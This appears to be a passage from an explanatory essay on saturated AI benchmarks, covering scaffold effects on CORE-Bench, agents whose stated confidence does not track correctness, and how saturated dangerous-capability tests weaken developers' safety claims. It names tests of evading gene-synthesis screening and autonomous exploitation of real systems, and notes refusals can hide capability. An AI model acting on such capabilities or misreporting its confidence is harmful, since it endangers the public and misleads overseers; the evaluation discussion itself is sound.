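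But accuracy on v1.1 does show how much the scaffold matters. The table gives three models' scores with different scaffolds, though the reasoning settings also vary somewhat between columns.

| Model | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |

Agents with equal scores can differ in which tasks they fail and how much they cost. Opus 4.5 failed seven tasks with OpenCode and seven with CORE-Agent, but only one task was the same. GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less than GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, although both scored 97.4%. In repeated runs of five agents, the average success rate was 93%, but the agents' average stated confidence was only 32%. Their confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong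 ones, so a user couldn't rely on it to decide which results to check.

However, 39 tasks are too few to measure rare failures. An agent that solves all 39 once could still fail about 7% of similar tasks. Nadgir and colleagues also tested 12 agents on 19 tasks, most of them from physics, engineering and economics, and the top five scored between about 90% and 100%. They conclude that the high accuracy carries over to other fields. This is plausible, but they had removed five tasks after examining ones these agents got wrong, which tends to raise scores.

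In another experiment, five of the researchers made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 new papers, half with GPT-5.4's help and half without generative AI. Working without AI took 2.11 times as long. Five of the 25 unaided attempts hit the three-hour limit, so the real speed-up may be larger. In 19 of the 25 aided attempts, the agent did essentially all the work. The experiment is better evidence about speed than about quality, because the participants were the study's own authors and knew when they had help, and nobody checked the results against a verified answer.

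Nadgir and colleagues argue against what they call "retire-and-replace", the habit of dropping a benchmark for a harder one as soon as its accuracy saturates. They say this may suit developers who are competing on accuracy, but it leaves out much of what a user needs to know. This is a good argument for reporting more than accuracy but a weaker one for keeping the old tasks, since researchers could also measure cost and reliability on a harder benchmark, and the experiment with people used new papers. Old tasks are most useful when they resemble work that people would give to an agent. For example, a company that needs to reproduce ordinary research code has more use for an agent's cost and failure rate on such jobs than for its score on much harder ones.

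### What an easy safety test can rule out

Developers also test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. An easy test might cover one step that any dangerous model should be able to do, so failing it is evidence that the model isn't dangerous. Passing it is weaker evidence of danger, because many harmless models can do it too.

Suppose that before the test we give a model a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that dangerous models pass 99% of the time.

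| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of danger if the model fails | Chance of danger if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 95% | 2% | 10% |

When most harmless models fail the test, a pass and a fail are both informative. Once 95% of them pass, the usual result is a pass, which leaves the chance of danger at about 10%. The developer has lost a way to rule out the danger but still has no good evidence that it exists.

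A model's failure is reassuring only if the test brings out its full ability. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting scored 94.9% with one scaffold and 51.3% with another, so a developer who had used only the second would have badly underestimated the model's ability. Safety training can also lead to underestimates by making a model refuse. For that reason, Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of its model without those safeguards (Anthropic's September *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026)).

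The test also has to measure something that matters in practice. One of Anthropic's biology tests checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, but this may not be reassuring. Anthropic doubts that the scores indicate much about whether the designs would work, so it plans to drop the test.

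### What developers rely on instead

In the same system card, Anthropic describes a saturated safety test, which checks whether a model could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of the automated research tests, so Anthropic didn't run them on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience using the model in their daily work, and judged that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. It also considered external testing by METR, a capability index based on Epoch AI's, and internal measures that showed no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress.

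Anthropic rated the risk as low but said it was less confident than before, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, had made the same complaint about an earlier model's system card, writing that the tests were "fully saturated and they're going on vibes". This criticism is a little unfair, since months of real research work can reveal weaknesses that a short test misses. But outsiders can't repeat the staff's judgement, many of the internal measures are secret, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. A shared set of longer research tasks would be easier to check.

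According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on simple thresholds for ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

The Mythos 5.1 card also reports a saturated test of whether a model can run an online influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with high risk. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. This is reasonable, but a developer that treats low scores as reassuring and high scores as inconclusive can never find a danger with that test. The developer needs another test that could give a conclusive result, such as an experiment with real people.

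Anthropic assumed that Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic training make known biological weapons, and applied safeguards without waiting for proof. For the more serious risk of novel weapons, it called its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and also relied on experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model. The experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas and made mistakes that took expertise to catch, so Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the few specialists such work requires.

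Harder tests can replace saturated ones, as in cybersecurity. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company wrote that existing cybersecurity benchmarks could no longer track progress. By September, Anthropic was reporting results on tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5.

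A sufficiently hard test can also provide direct evidence of danger that beginners' hacking exercises cannot, however many a model passes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a model reaches the company's Critical level of cybersecurity risk if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra can do this with the right tools and access, and that the company strengthened its protections as a result.

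The easier tests can still help rule out dangers in weaker models. A company can't withdraw a small model after releasing it for anyone to download, so it has good reason to check first whether the model fails these tests.
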